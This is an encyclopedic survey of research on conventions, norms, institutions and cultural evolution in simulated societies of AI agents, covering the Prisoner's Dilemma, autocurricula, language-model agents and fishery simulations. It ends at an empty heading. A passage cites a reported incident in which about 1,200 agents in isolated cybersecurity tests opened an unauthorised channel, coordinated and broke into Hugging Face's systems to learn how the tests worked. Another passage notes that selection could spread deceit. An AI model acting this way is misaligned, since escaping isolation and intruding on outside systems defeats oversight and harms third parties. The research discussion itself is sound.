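# Cultural evolution and institutions among artificial agents

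## Conventions, norms, institutions and cultural evolution

The study of cultural evolution and institutions among artificial agents is a branch of Cooperative AI, which studies how agents, human or machine, can improve their joint welfare. Researchers rebuild social structures familiar from biology and human history, such as conventions, norms, reputation and self-government, in small simulated worlds populated by computer programs. They hope to learn how such structures arise, and to prepare for a time when many AI agents deal with one another. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) named and outlined the field. It lists four things that cooperation may require: understanding between agents, communication, the ability to make commitments, and supporting institutions. Institutions come last because they matter most where the other three fall short, as a game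 with two players and two moves can show.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. Dafoe and colleagues give the game these payoffs, with the row player's number first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 1.5 and cooperating earns 1. If the other player defects, defecting earns 0 and cooperating loses 0.5. Defecting is better by 0.5 in both cases, so two players who care only about their own payoff both defect and get nothing, though they could have had 1 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. The game is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly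 but all would be better off if none did.

Better understanding does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the players already know everything about the game. Talking does not help either, though it does in some other games, such as the Stag Hunt. In that game, two hunters earn 1 each if both hunt stag, a hunter who hunts hare earns 0 whatever the other does, and a hunter who hunts stag alone loses 1.2. If one hunter announces a plan to hunt stag and the other believes it, the listener will want to hunt stag too, which gives the speaker a reason to follow through. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a speaker who promises to cooperate gains 0.5 by breaking the promise if the listener cooperates, and the listener does better to defect even when certain that the promise is sincere.

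Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, point out that many real people do cooperate in anonymous, one-shot games of this kind, and that a chance to talk and make promises beforehand affects how well they do. The argument above still holds, since it concerns players who care only about the payoffs in the table. But people do bring something to the laboratory that the table leaves out, and Richerson and colleagues trace much of it to long participation in particular institutions.

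A conditional commitment would solve the dilemma for purely selfish players. If one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates. The hard part is making the commitment binding, and one way to do that is to repeat the game. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. If each round is followed by another with probability *p*, constant cooperation against tit-for-tat earns 1 per round, or 1/(1 − *p*) in total on average, while constant defection earns 1.5 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperation therefore earns more when *p* is greater than one third, but not with strangers who will probably never meet again.

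### Why alignment leaves the dilemma in place

Most AI safety research deals with alignment, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines as the problem of getting a single AI system to act in line with the wishes and values of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. Suppose two perfectly aligned agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs going to their principals. Each agent serves its own principal better by defecting, so both defect and both principals get 0, even though neither agent has malfunctioned.

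Dafoe and colleagues distinguish alignment, a "vertical" problem between a human who has the final word and a machine that should follow, from cooperative AI, which deals with "horizontal" problems among several principals whose preferences all count. Cooperative AI takes those preferences as given. Hammond and colleagues concede that agents can do less for principals who are badly at odds, but they think pure conflict is fairly rare. They sort failures into three kinds: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to work together; and collusion, where agents cooperate although others would rather they competed, as when sellers keep prices high. Whether cooperation is desirable therefore depends on who is left out of it.

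The horizontal problem is becoming a practical one. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and other funders, describes most current multi-agent systems as teams under a single principal, and mixed populations of agents from different principals as only beginning to appear. The field's boundaries are still unclear. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, aims to improve "cooperative intelligence", the skills needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, but says researchers have yet to define those skills fully.

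### Three kinds of social structure

Economists and political scientists use "institution" broadly to mean a system of beliefs, norms or rules that sets the rules of the game for a group. Dafoe and colleagues adopt this sense, which covers everything from a habit to a constitution, and distinguish conventions, norms and formal institutions within it.

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that each agent wants to follow because the others do. Driving on the right is the standard example. Driving on the left would work just as well, but once everyone else drives on the right, no driver gains by switching, so the convention lasts without enforcement. Conventions suit situations like the Stag Hunt, where the players' interests agree and the difficulty is to settle on the same choice.

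A norm is a shared pattern of approval and disapproval, upheld by informal rewards or punishments. For instance, diners are not supposed to reserve tables at five restaurants and cancel four of them at the last minute. Doing so would often suit them, but they refrain largely because of what other people would think. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses this example to show how a careless AI assistant could erode a human norm, since an assistant told to find a table might well book many and cancel most of them.

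A norm can make cooperation the better choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma if bystanders sanction defectors. A sanction is a reward or punishment that one agent gives another for its conduct, in this case a punishment that lowers the defector's payoff by *s*. Defecting then earns 1.5 − *s* against a cooperator and −*s* against a defector, while cooperating still earns 1 and −0.5. Cooperation is better in both cases once *s* is above 0.5. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure*, part of an introductory course, makes the same point with an exercise about two prisoners from a criminal community that despises informers, where silence becomes the selfish choice. The calculation assumes that somebody is willing to punish defectors even though punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, which poses another dilemma.

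A well-enforced norm can look just like a convention, because sanctions make it in everyone's interest to comply. Some scholars therefore treat norms as another kind of equilibrium. The difference appears when sanctions stop, since drivers would still keep to the right but at least some diners would start booking more tables than they need.

In the narrow sense, an institution has formal rules and roles. A town's parking regulations, for example, consist of a written time limit, a warden who checks it, a set fine and perhaps an office that hears appeals. A motorist who overstays may have to pay the fine even if no passer-by disapproves.

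Dafoe and colleagues place institutions on three scales:

- from emergent to designed, according to whether the institution grew out of many people's behaviour or somebody planned it;
- from informal to formal, according to whether it rests on shared expectations or on explicit rules;
- from decentralised to centralised, according to whether the members uphold it among themselves or an authority does it for them.

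The scales tend to go together, but not always, and an institution can move along them. Drivers in many places settled on a side of the road before any law required it. Users of file-sharing systems may begin by refusing to share with people who share nothing, and programmers can later write the same rule into the software, so that it slows downloads for anyone who does not contribute. In a peer-to-peer network, which has no central server, the rule is then designed and formal, but still no authority enforces it.

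In the four-part scheme, institutions can help players settle on one equilibrium among several, as a convention does, or they can change the game itself, by altering the payoffs or by linking one game to another so that what players do now has consequences later. Dafoe and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that "changing the game" is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem. It is also a task for someone who looks at the whole population, whereas the other three capabilities in the scheme belong mostly to individual agents.

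### Cultural evolution

People can design institutions, but most of the institutions they live under accumulated over generations. Richerson and colleagues regard institutions as products of cultural evolution. They observe that peoples with the same environment and technology often have quite different institutions, which is hard to explain if institutions follow directly from human nature or from a rational response to circumstances.

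Culture in this sense is any information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from one another by teaching, imitation or other social means. The claim that culture evolves is literal. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. While all three hold, a population will change by natural selection. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, and wrote that the resemblance between parent and offspring could just as well be cultural. Vallinder and Hughes state the conditions for culture as variation (people hold different ideas and do things differently), transmission (they pass these on) and selection (some ideas and practices spread more readily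 than others).

*The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* uses an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, the preparation of bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide. Long leaching and toasting make the root edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste still do serious harm over time, so a cook who skips a step will notice nothing wrong. If households differ in how thoroughly they process the root, the young learn the method by copying, and thorough households stay healthier and so have more members to copy, then thorough processing will spread even if nobody ever knows why it works.

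Cultural evolution differs from genetic evolution in several ways that affect what to expect from a simulated society. Genes pass from parent to child, whereas people pick up habits from friends, teachers and strangers, so a new practice can spread through a population well within a lifetime. Cultural transmission also tolerates much larger copying errors than genetic transmission, and it may not involve discrete units like genes. People imitate selectively, and Richerson and colleagues list rules of thumb such as copying the successful, the prestigious or the majority. Finally, genetic mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful, while people who try something new usually have some idea of what might work.

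These differences make cultural evolution faster and can also change its direction. A habit that people catch from their peers may spread even though it harms those who have it. Copying the majority keeps each group uniform and so preserves the differences between groups, which allows groups to compete through their customs. Richerson and colleagues give the example of the Nuer and the Dinka, cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan. Nuer customs about bridewealth, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's, helped them to maintain larger tribes and field larger forces, and in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries they expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense. Many Dinka lineages joined Nuer tribes, so their genes survived even as Nuer customs replaced their own.

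Researchers disagree about how much of human cooperation this kind of group competition explains, and Richerson and colleagues call their own emphasis on it controversial. They quote and disagree with the biologist Richard Alexander, who held that cultural novelties spread only through the behaviour of creatures that are replicating their genes. Lewontin's conditions do not depend on how this dispute is resolved.

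In any population of copiers, a steady trend is not by itself evidence that selection is favouring better variants. The population can change with no selection at all if there is a copying bias, meaning that copies tend to differ from their originals in one direction, as when every retelling of a story leaves it a little shorter. Copying also need not lead to accumulation. Boyd and Richerson, in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, find socially learned differences in many animals, but behaviour that builds up until no individual could have invented it alone only in humans, song birds and perhaps chimpanzees. Agents that copy one another have the first kind of culture, but a separate test is needed to show whether they have the second.

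### Two kinds of artificial agent

A reinforcement-learning agent starts without knowledge and learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, such as the nearby squares of a grid, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, is usually encoded in a neural network, which a learning algorithm adjusts to make actions that led to more reward more likely. To the agent, other agents are at first just part of the environment, but they are learning too, so actions that earned reward early in training may stop doing so later. Cooperation seldom consists of a single action and may require a long series of them, such as leaving enough fish in a pond. Dafoe and colleagues note that these agents can learn to cooperate through experience, without reasoning about each other's minds, and they count a policy that has adapted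 to others' behaviour as a form of understanding. A convention among these agents is a regularity in their trained policies, which can have come only from the rewards, environment and learning algorithm that the experimenter chose.

A language-model agent makes its decisions using a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of mostly human-written text. The experimenter describes the situation in a prompt, the model generates a reply, and a program extracts the decision from it. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, agents decide how much of a resource to give away, and they work from three prompts. One explains the rules, one asks for a strategy, and one, used at each decision, supplies that strategy, both parties' resources and information about the recipient's past conduct. The underlying model does not change, so whatever an agent remembers or inherits is text in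 its prompt, and it learns from another agent when that agent's words are included there. Vallinder and Hughes argue that language-model agents in real use will meet all three conditions for cultural evolution: they vary because their models and prompts vary, they pass on behaviour from earlier models to later ones or from agent to agent, and users and developers keep the ones that do their tasks well. Unlike a reinforcement-learning agent, however, a language-model agent has already absorbed a great deal of human culture from its training text. It may propose a fair rule in its first reply, which makes it hard to tell whether the rule arose in the simulated society or came from that text.

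## What the research is meant to achieve

Whether it matters that a language model already knows human rules of fairness depends on what the experiment is for. Researchers in this field have at least four goals:

| Goal | What would count as success |
|---|---|
| More capable agents | Agents keep acquiring new skills because they live among other agents, and researchers need not design each new task |
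| Agents that can build and follow institutions | Agents work out the norms of an unfamiliar group, keep to them, and help to repair them when they fail |
| Forecasts about deployed agents | Predictions made before a release match what populations of agents do after it |
| Explanations of human institutions | Models reproduce known facts about human groups from the same causes, and predict new ones |

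Researchers often have several of these goals. Edward Hughes, formerly at Google DeepMind, has co-written papers in support of all four.

### More capable agents through social pressure

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a manifesto for multi-agent research, opens with a single-player version of Go in which the player places black stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a learner who finds it has nothing more to learn. If a second player adds a white stone after each black one, blocking the first player's plans, the game becomes ordinary Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

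Leibo and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to adapt to many complex environments. By this definition, an agent that learns alone can become only as intelligent as its environments require, so researchers have to keep building new ones, which is about as laborious as designing video games. They call this bottleneck the "problem problem". They propose that in nature, living things created problems for one another without a designer. For instance, early photosynthesising organisms produced most of the oxygen in the atmosphere, on which many later organisms came to depend.

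Learning agents can do the same. When some of them change their behaviour, another agent's policy may lose value relative to its alternatives. Leibo and colleagues call such a change a challenge. The affected agent then tries new behaviour simply because it is still pursuing reward, and this becomes a challenge for the others. The resulting sequence of challenges is an autocurriculum, a curriculum that the learners generate for themselves.

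The argument also assumes that carrying out a decision takes skill. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can defect simply by choosing to, but an agent in a simulated landscape that would do better by guarding a patch of food must learn a long series of movements. When other agents change which behavior is best, the agent therefore has to learn how to carry out the new behavior, and it gains new abilities by doing so.

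The clearest examples come from competition. AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs, improved by playing against themselves, so they always had an opponent of suitable strength. AlphaZero learned to make sacrifices in chess that surprised human experts and have since influenced professional play.

Challenges can also arise inside a group. A pasture shared by many herders is a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to keep people out of and that each user depletes it for the others. One herder's restraint makes too little difference to save the pasture. A critical fraction of the herders has to change its behaviour, and an institution can bring this about, for example by sanctioning those who overgraze. Leibo and colleagues therefore regard a new institution as an innovation made by the group as a whole.

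The institution then needs upkeep. Each herder would prefer that somebody else watch for offenders and punish them. An agent that cooperates but leaves the punishing to others is a second-order free rider. The group can hire a guard, but then somebody has to check on the guard. Leibo and colleagues call this the "no-free-lunch" property of social dilemmas, meaning that solving one creates another. If the successive dilemmas grow in scope and complexity, they too form an autocurriculum, and the group has to build ever more elaborate institutions.

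Other theorists have proposed ways out of this regress, and Leibo and colleagues respond to three of them. The first is that punishing may take far fewer resources than cooperating. They accept this where offences are easy to see, as in the use of farmland, but point out that monitoring often takes a lot of resources. The second is that many punishers can act together, but then the group has to devote resources to coordination. The third is that shirkers may also lose their reputation in other dealings, but this gives people a reason to inflate their reputations, and somebody has to keep the record accurate.

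These replies make it plausible that some burden always remains, but they do not establish that each new dilemma is as hard as the one before. If the pasture is valuable and guarding it is a small burden, the next dilemma is small and the sequence may soon end. Leibo and colleagues list a formal statement of the property, and experiments that could refute it, among their open questions.

### Cycles and feedback loops

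A sequence of challenges can also repeat in a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, paper does best when most of the population plays rock. As paper spreads, scissors does best, and as scissors spreads, rock does best again. The players keep adapting but never learn anything new. Leibo and colleagues concede that this can happen in richer games, particularly when agents forget old strategies, because a strategy that died out long ago can then return and win. Designers of self-play programs reduce the risk by training each new version against a large and varied collection of old ones.

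The manifesto must also explain why other animals, which live under social pressure too, have not matched human achievements such as going to the moon. Leibo and colleagues answer that humans have an exceptionally long cultural memory, which keeps them from losing old solutions and repeating the same cycle. They describe two feedback loops, each combining a source of challenges with a ratchet that preserves the solutions.

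In the cumulative culture loop, a growing population competes harder for limited resources, which gives people a reason to innovate. Others copy the innovations that help, and the population grows further. A larger population is also less likely to lose a skill by accident, for example when the only master of a craft dies. The loop continues until the population reaches a limit that no further innovation can overcome.

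The self-domestication loop starts with larger groups, which give free riders and violent men more opportunity. Small-scale societies often punished aggression with death, which over many generations would have made people genetically less aggressive, much as domestication may have turned wolves into dogs. Calmer people tolerate strangers better, which may have helped communication and eventually language to develop. Language makes gossip more accurate and punishment easier to coordinate, which strengthens the institutions that punish offenders.

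Both loops are hypotheses about human prehistory, and they weaken the case that social pressure is a sufficient cause. The cumulative culture loop needs faithful copying and the self-domestication loop needs genetic change. A population of reinforcement-learning agents has neither unless someone builds it in. Leibo and colleagues left open how to implement such loops on a computer.

Five years later, Leibo and a different group of co-authors judged that the problem remained unsolved. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024), they wrote that multi-agent algorithms "still fail at compounding innovation", meaning innovation that builds on earlier innovation. Learning usually settles into a fixed pattern or a cycle. Arms races help for a while, but in two-player zero-sum games, better players are left with a small set of strategies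 that beat one another in a circle. Copying adds nothing new, because agents can only copy behaviour that another agent already shows. They still favour the social route. They think that competition for resources, arms races, relationships between individuals and cumulative culture have each had partial success, and that a system combining them would be more likely to work.

Telling real progress from repetition requires a definition of endless novelty. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives one that depends on an observer. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting a system's product number *T* after studying the first *t* products. The system is novel if, for any fixed *t*, there is always a later product with a larger error. It is learnable if the error for a given product falls as *t* increases.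 A system with both properties is open-ended. A television showing random noise is not open-ended, because the observer soon learns everything there is to learn about the noise. AlphaGo is open-ended, though only within Go, because human players learned from its games and it kept surprising them. Another DeepMind agent, AdA, trained on 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world, but its new abilities levelled off after about a month because the tasks and its neural network were not rich enough.

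Social pressure has a similar limit. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) restates the autocurriculum argument and raises the possibility of unbounded innovation, limited only by the strategies the environment permits and the agents' capacity to learn. But in most experiments, the experimenter has fixed both.

Language models have revived the idea in a different form. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) attributes innovation to groups and sketches an artificial research community where some agents lead projects, others try to replicate the results, and artificial funding agencies decide which groups to support. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats coordination among many agents as a plausible route to superhuman ability. It also observes that human organisations gain a good deal from specialisation, but leaves open whether many copies of one language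 model with different prompts would gain in the same way.

### Hughes's proposal

The manifesto expresses a hope for intelligence in general. Hughes (2022) applied a similar idea to cooperation in an April 2022 seminar, *Cultural Evolution as a Cooperative AI Generating Algorithm*. He called cultural evolution "the fastest known intelligence generating algorithm" and credited it with steadily improving human understanding, communication, commitments and institutions, the four capabilities in Dafoe and colleagues' scheme. He proposed first using reinforcement learning to produce agents that can learn from others. This social learning would then give rise to "cognitive gadgets", ways of thinking that individuals acquire from their culture. He presented this as a tractable and neglected path to AI that is cooperative, generally capable and safe.

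*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) introduced an agent that could imitate others in tasks it had never encountered. A DeepMind overview, *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), presented such imitation as a step towards using cultural evolution to build more general agents. Imitation provides only transmission, so variation and selection have to come from elsewhere, and the safety of the result depends on what the selection favours. For example, a population selected for winning negotiations might well pass on increasingly effective methods of deceit.

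In a later podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies* (January 2025), Hughes described science as the main driver of cultural evolution since the Enlightenment and looked forward to AI agents that form and test hypotheses together with human scientists. Asked how developers should design AI now, he called for more evaluations of how it affects society over time. The Foresight Institute's profile *Ed Hughes* lists him as chief scientist of Inherent, a London laboratory building AI that discovers new knowledge. He thus still aims to generate capability in his work on AI for science, but his work on cooperation has turned mainly to measurement.

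### Agents that can build and follow institutions

Dafoe and colleagues want to give machines the skills they need to cooperate, and they use self-driving cars as an example. A car needs to handle the local conventions of the road. It may also need to cross a lane of busy traffic, and another driver will make room only if confident that the car won't stay in the lane. Their open problems include how to build agents that can apply a norm in new circumstances and with new partners, and how mixed groups of humans and machines devise and enforce norms.

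To measure progress, researchers must first be able to tell when an agent is following a norm. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines behaviour as normative when a widespread, conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it. An agent that shares its food is following a norm only if agents in its society regularly reward sharing or punish hoarding. Agents don't need to be able to state the norm, so the definition can cover reinforcement-learning agents that have no language.

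Skill at building institutions can also be dangerous. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks and developed shared conventions, and about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the tests worked.

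Törnberg distinguishes collective capability, what a population of agents can accomplish, from collective alignment, whether its activities stay within human purposes and limits. The agents in July had a great deal of capability but little alignment. Törnberg proposes placing matched populations of agents under different rules and measuring both capability and alignment. Human institutions may not work for agents, because many rely on lasting identities and reputations, and an operator can copy or replace an agent.

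### Forecasts about deployed agents

Vallinder and Hughes say that they use artificial societies to understand the future deployment of AI, and that they are not doing agent-based modelling, which simulates a society through its individual members. In their donation experiment, each new generation of agents sees the strategies of the most successful old ones. A new generation represents a release of new models or prompts, or users switching away from agents that serve them badly. They acknowledge that real releases and users' decisions to switch are not synchronised in this way.

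The argument for such forecasts is that most safety evaluations look at a single exchange between one model and one human, so they would miss an effect that appears only after agents have copied one another many times. In *Cultural Evolution and Cooperation in AI Agents*, Vallinder asks whether desirable behaviour stays stable under these evolutionary pressures, and argues for more extensive benchmarks to find out. Researchers would need to repeat a benchmark for every new model, because Vallinder and Hughes found large differences between the three models they compared, and the developers have since replaced all three.

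Deployed agents will also deal with people. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a few bots acting at random helped networks of humans to coordinate, an effect that could never be observed in a society made up only of AI agents. In the interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Hughes suggested putting human players among the agents to confirm or refute the relevance of such experiments. This was difficult when people had to steer a figure around a grid with a game controller, but in a text-based game they can type.

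### Explanations of human institutions

In the interview, Hughes also explained what a controlled experiment can add to history. His example was Törbel, a Swiss mountain village that the economist Elinor Ostrom used in her work on common-pool resources. A rule from 1517 forbids any citizen to send more cows to the common pasture than he can feed over the winter, and a local official can fine offenders. The records show that the arrangement lasted, but not what would have happened without the fines. In a laboratory, a researcher can give one group of students a means of punishment and withhold it from another. A simulation allows the same comparison over many generations.

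In *Collective cooperative intelligence*, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) write that researchers still have a poor understanding of how intelligent actors come to cooperate in complex environments. They want to combine complex systems science, which studies how large-scale patterns arise from many interactions, with multi-agent reinforcement learning.

A simulation can reproduce the behaviour of a human village without explaining it. Han and colleagues warn that similar behaviour need not come from similar thinking. A villager may keep to a grazing quota for fear of the neighbours, while a language model may do so because it was trained on text in which people praise restraint. If the neighbours stopped caring, the villager might start to overgraze while the model kept to the quota, and a researcher relying on the model would predict the wrong outcome.

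### Where the goals conflict

A model of human society needs human-like agents, while a forecast about deployed AI needs the agents that people will deploy. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Hughes said that in preliminary tests, agents running on Anthropic's Claude punished a player who had refused to help a defector as much as one who had refused for no good reason. Most people would think the first refusal justified. A researcher modeling human norms should therefore correct this behavior, but a researcher forecasting what deployed agents will do should keep it, because correcting it would make the forecast inaccurate.

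Researchers face a similar choice about what a language model has learned from human text. That knowledge belongs in a forecast, since deployed agents will have learned the same things, but it undermines a study of how people first arrived at a norm, because the model may have already learned the norm from the text. Reinforcement-learning agents avoid this problem, but they start from a blank slate. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that humans and other social mammals do not learn to cooperate this way, because they inherit hormonal and neural systems that help them form bonds.

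Developing capable agents can also conflict with building effective institutions. An autocurriculum requires agents to never settle into fixed behaviour, but people generally want an institution to be stable. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues add that when biological units merge into a larger whole, the units tend to become simpler. Social insects, for example, have specialised castes with reduced brains. Clever members are more useful to a group but harder to control, so an institution that controls its members very well may hold back their development.

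Researchers do not always say which goal they are pursuing. *TerraLingua* (2026) presents a simulated world of language-model agents for studying when open-ended cultural change arises in artificial populations, and also suggests using such a world to model how a new law would change collective behaviour. The simulated agents should resemble those in use if the law is meant for AI agents, but if it is meant for people, researchers first have to show that the agents respond to laws as people do.

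## How a social structure is reduced to a closed environment

Whichever of these goals researchers pursue, they work in closed environments, simulated worlds in which the experimenter chooses the agents, the dilemma they face, what they can do and see, what earns them reward, how they learn or when new agents replace them, and which rules are built in. The experimenter also chooses what to measure. Each of these choices leaves out something that matters in a real village, and some almost determine the result in advance.

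### A fishery in one equation

A small fishery can illustrate these choices. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, used it in GovSim, a simulation where language-model agents share a lake. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month five fishers choose their catches, and whatever they leave in the water doubles, up to the limit. If *S* is the stock at the start of one month, the stock at the start of the next is

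*S*(next) = min(100, 2 × (*S* − total catch)).

If five fishers each catch 10 tons a month from a full lake of 100 tons, the remaining 50 tons double to 100, so they can continue indefinitely. If they each catch 12 tons, the remaining 40 grow back to only 80. Catching 12 each again in the second month leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month they want 60 tons but only 40 remain, so they take 8 each, which empties the lake permanently. Each has caught 32 tons over the three months, only 2 more than if they had caught 10 a month.

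The equation omits bad years, fuel costs and the difference between young and old fish, but the lake it describes is still a common-pool resource.

Changing a single number can change the problem the fishery poses. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) uses the same equation but requires each of the five agents to have seven tons a month. In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it holds only 56 tons. It can then supply 28 tons a month while the agents need 35, so restraint alone cannot save everyone. The group has to live on savings, remove members or let somebody starve.

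### How strong the temptation is

Suppose one fisher takes 20 tons in one month while the others take 10 each. The stock falls to 80 tons, and the group can now take only 40 tons a month without shrinking it further, so each fisher's sustainable share drops from 10 tons to 8. If the group then keeps the stock at 80 tons, the greedy fisher loses 2 tons a month, which cancels the 10-ton gain after five months. The greedy fisher therefore ends up with more fish only if fewer than five months remain.

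The same calculation works for any number of fishers. If *n* fishers share the lake, an extra catch of *x* tons lowers each one's sustainable share by *x*/*n* a month. Over *R* remaining months, the greedy fisher gains *x* and loses *xR*/*n*, and so comes out ahead whenever *R* is smaller than *n*. In a 12-month game, a sole owner would overfish only in the last month, one of five fishers would start in the eighth, and one of twelve would start in the first. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) state the general principle that agents keep taking more as long as each one's share of the damage is smaller than the gain.

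The result also depends on how the other fishers respond. If everyone catches 6 tons the following month, the lake recovers fully, and the greedy fisher loses 4 tons that month but still comes out 6 ahead. If the others empty the lake, the greedy fisher gets 20 tons the first month, 16 the second (a fifth of the 80 in the lake), and nothing after that. The total of 36 tons is less than restraint would have yielded if at least three months remained after the first. Norms and institutions can work by changing how the others respond, even when the lake stays the same.

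Fishers have more reason to overfish when they know which month is the last. Fish left in the lake at the end are worthless to them, so selfish fishers will take everything that month. A ton left in the water the month before becomes two tons, but five fishers will divide them, so whoever left it gets back only 0.4 tons. That fisher would do better to take the ton, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Perfectly selfish fishers who all reason this way empty the lake in the first month and get 20 tons each, when they could have had 120.

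### The Markov game

Researchers who work with learning agents usually describe such a world as a partially observable Markov game. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the current actions. "Partially observable" means that an agent may see only part of the state. Perolat and colleagues define the game with these elements:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the fishery |
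|---|---|---|
| *N* | The number of agents | 5 |
| 𝒮 | The set of possible states, each written *s* | Every combination of stock, month and last month's catches |
| *O*(*s*, *i*) | What agent *i* observes in state *s* | Perhaps the stock but not the others' catches |
| 𝒜ⁱ | The actions open to agent *i*, each written *a*ⁱ | Any whole number of tons up to the stock |
| 𝒯(*s*, *a*¹, …, *a*ᴺ) | The probability of each possible next state, given the state and everyone's actions | The fishery equation, which leaves nothing to chance |
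| *r*ⁱ(*s*, *a*¹, …, *a*ᴺ) | Agent *i*'s reward | The tons that agent *i* catches |
| πⁱ | Agent *i*'s policy: the probability of each action, given what it observes | "Take a tenth of the stock" |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1 | How much next month's fish count compared with this month's |

Each agent tries to find a policy that gives a high value of

*V*ⁱ(*s*₀) = E[ Σ γᵗ *r*ⁱ(*s*ₜ, **a**ₜ) ].

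Here *s*₀ is the starting state, *s*ₜ is the state at step *t*, and **a**ₜ is the list of all agents' actions at that step. Σ sums over every step from *t* = 0, and E is the average over all random outcomes. Perolat and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

In a fishery with no final month, γ replaces the number of remaining months in the calculation. If the group keeps the lake at its new, lower level, a fisher who takes an extra *x* loses (*x*/*n*) × γ/(1 − γ) in future fish. The fisher still has a net gain if γ/(1 − γ) is smaller than *n*, which for five fishers means a γ below 5/6.

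The reward function contains only what the experimenter puts there. A fisher's dislike of cheating neighbours, for example, is absent from this game unless the experimenter adds it to *r*ⁱ.

Reinforcement-learning agents adjust πⁱ over many repetitions of the game. Perolat and colleagues point out that independent learning breaks the Markov assumption, because the other agents keep learning. Nothing in the set-up makes a language-model agent maximise *V*ⁱ, so the experimenter has to state its goals in the prompt. Piatti and colleagues wrote instructions meant to encourage neither greed nor cooperation. In generational experiments such as Vallinder and Hughes's donation game, the experimenter also decides, outside the game, which agents survive to influence the next generation.

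### Built-in rules and emergent ones

A catch limit can enter the fishery in three ways. The experimenter can remove every action above 10 tons from 𝒜ⁱ, so nobody can break the limit. The experimenter can instead subtract a fine from *r*ⁱ. Or the fishers can come to punish anyone who takes more than 10 tons, so the limit exists only in their policies. A rule has emerged only in the last case, and even then the experimenter must have given the fishers a way to punish.

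In most experiments, researchers build in part of an institution and leave the rest to the agents. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), some berries are forbidden and the environment marks every offender, but the agents have to learn to punish and to obey. Rehm's agents write their own laws as short computer programs, but Rehm supplied the majority vote and a checker that rejects certain laws.

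Researchers can test how much depends on the built-in parts by removing them. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) gave groups of six language-model agents energy balances, daily charges, elections and a way to give one another energy. In a world without paid work, the agents sent 76 public messages but never gave anything away. In 12 worlds with three paid tasks a day, they made 86 transfers, many of which kept a recipient from running out of energy. In four further worlds where energy no longer affected survival, the agents made 1 transfer in total, compared with 41 in matched worlds where it did. They still competed for the tasks.

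The comparison with paid work is weak because it rests on a single world without paid work, where a limit on calls to the language model ended all six agents' participation while they still had energy. The energy comparison is stronger, and suggests that agents helped one another largely because the experimenter had made running out of energy fatal.

### Payoff tables

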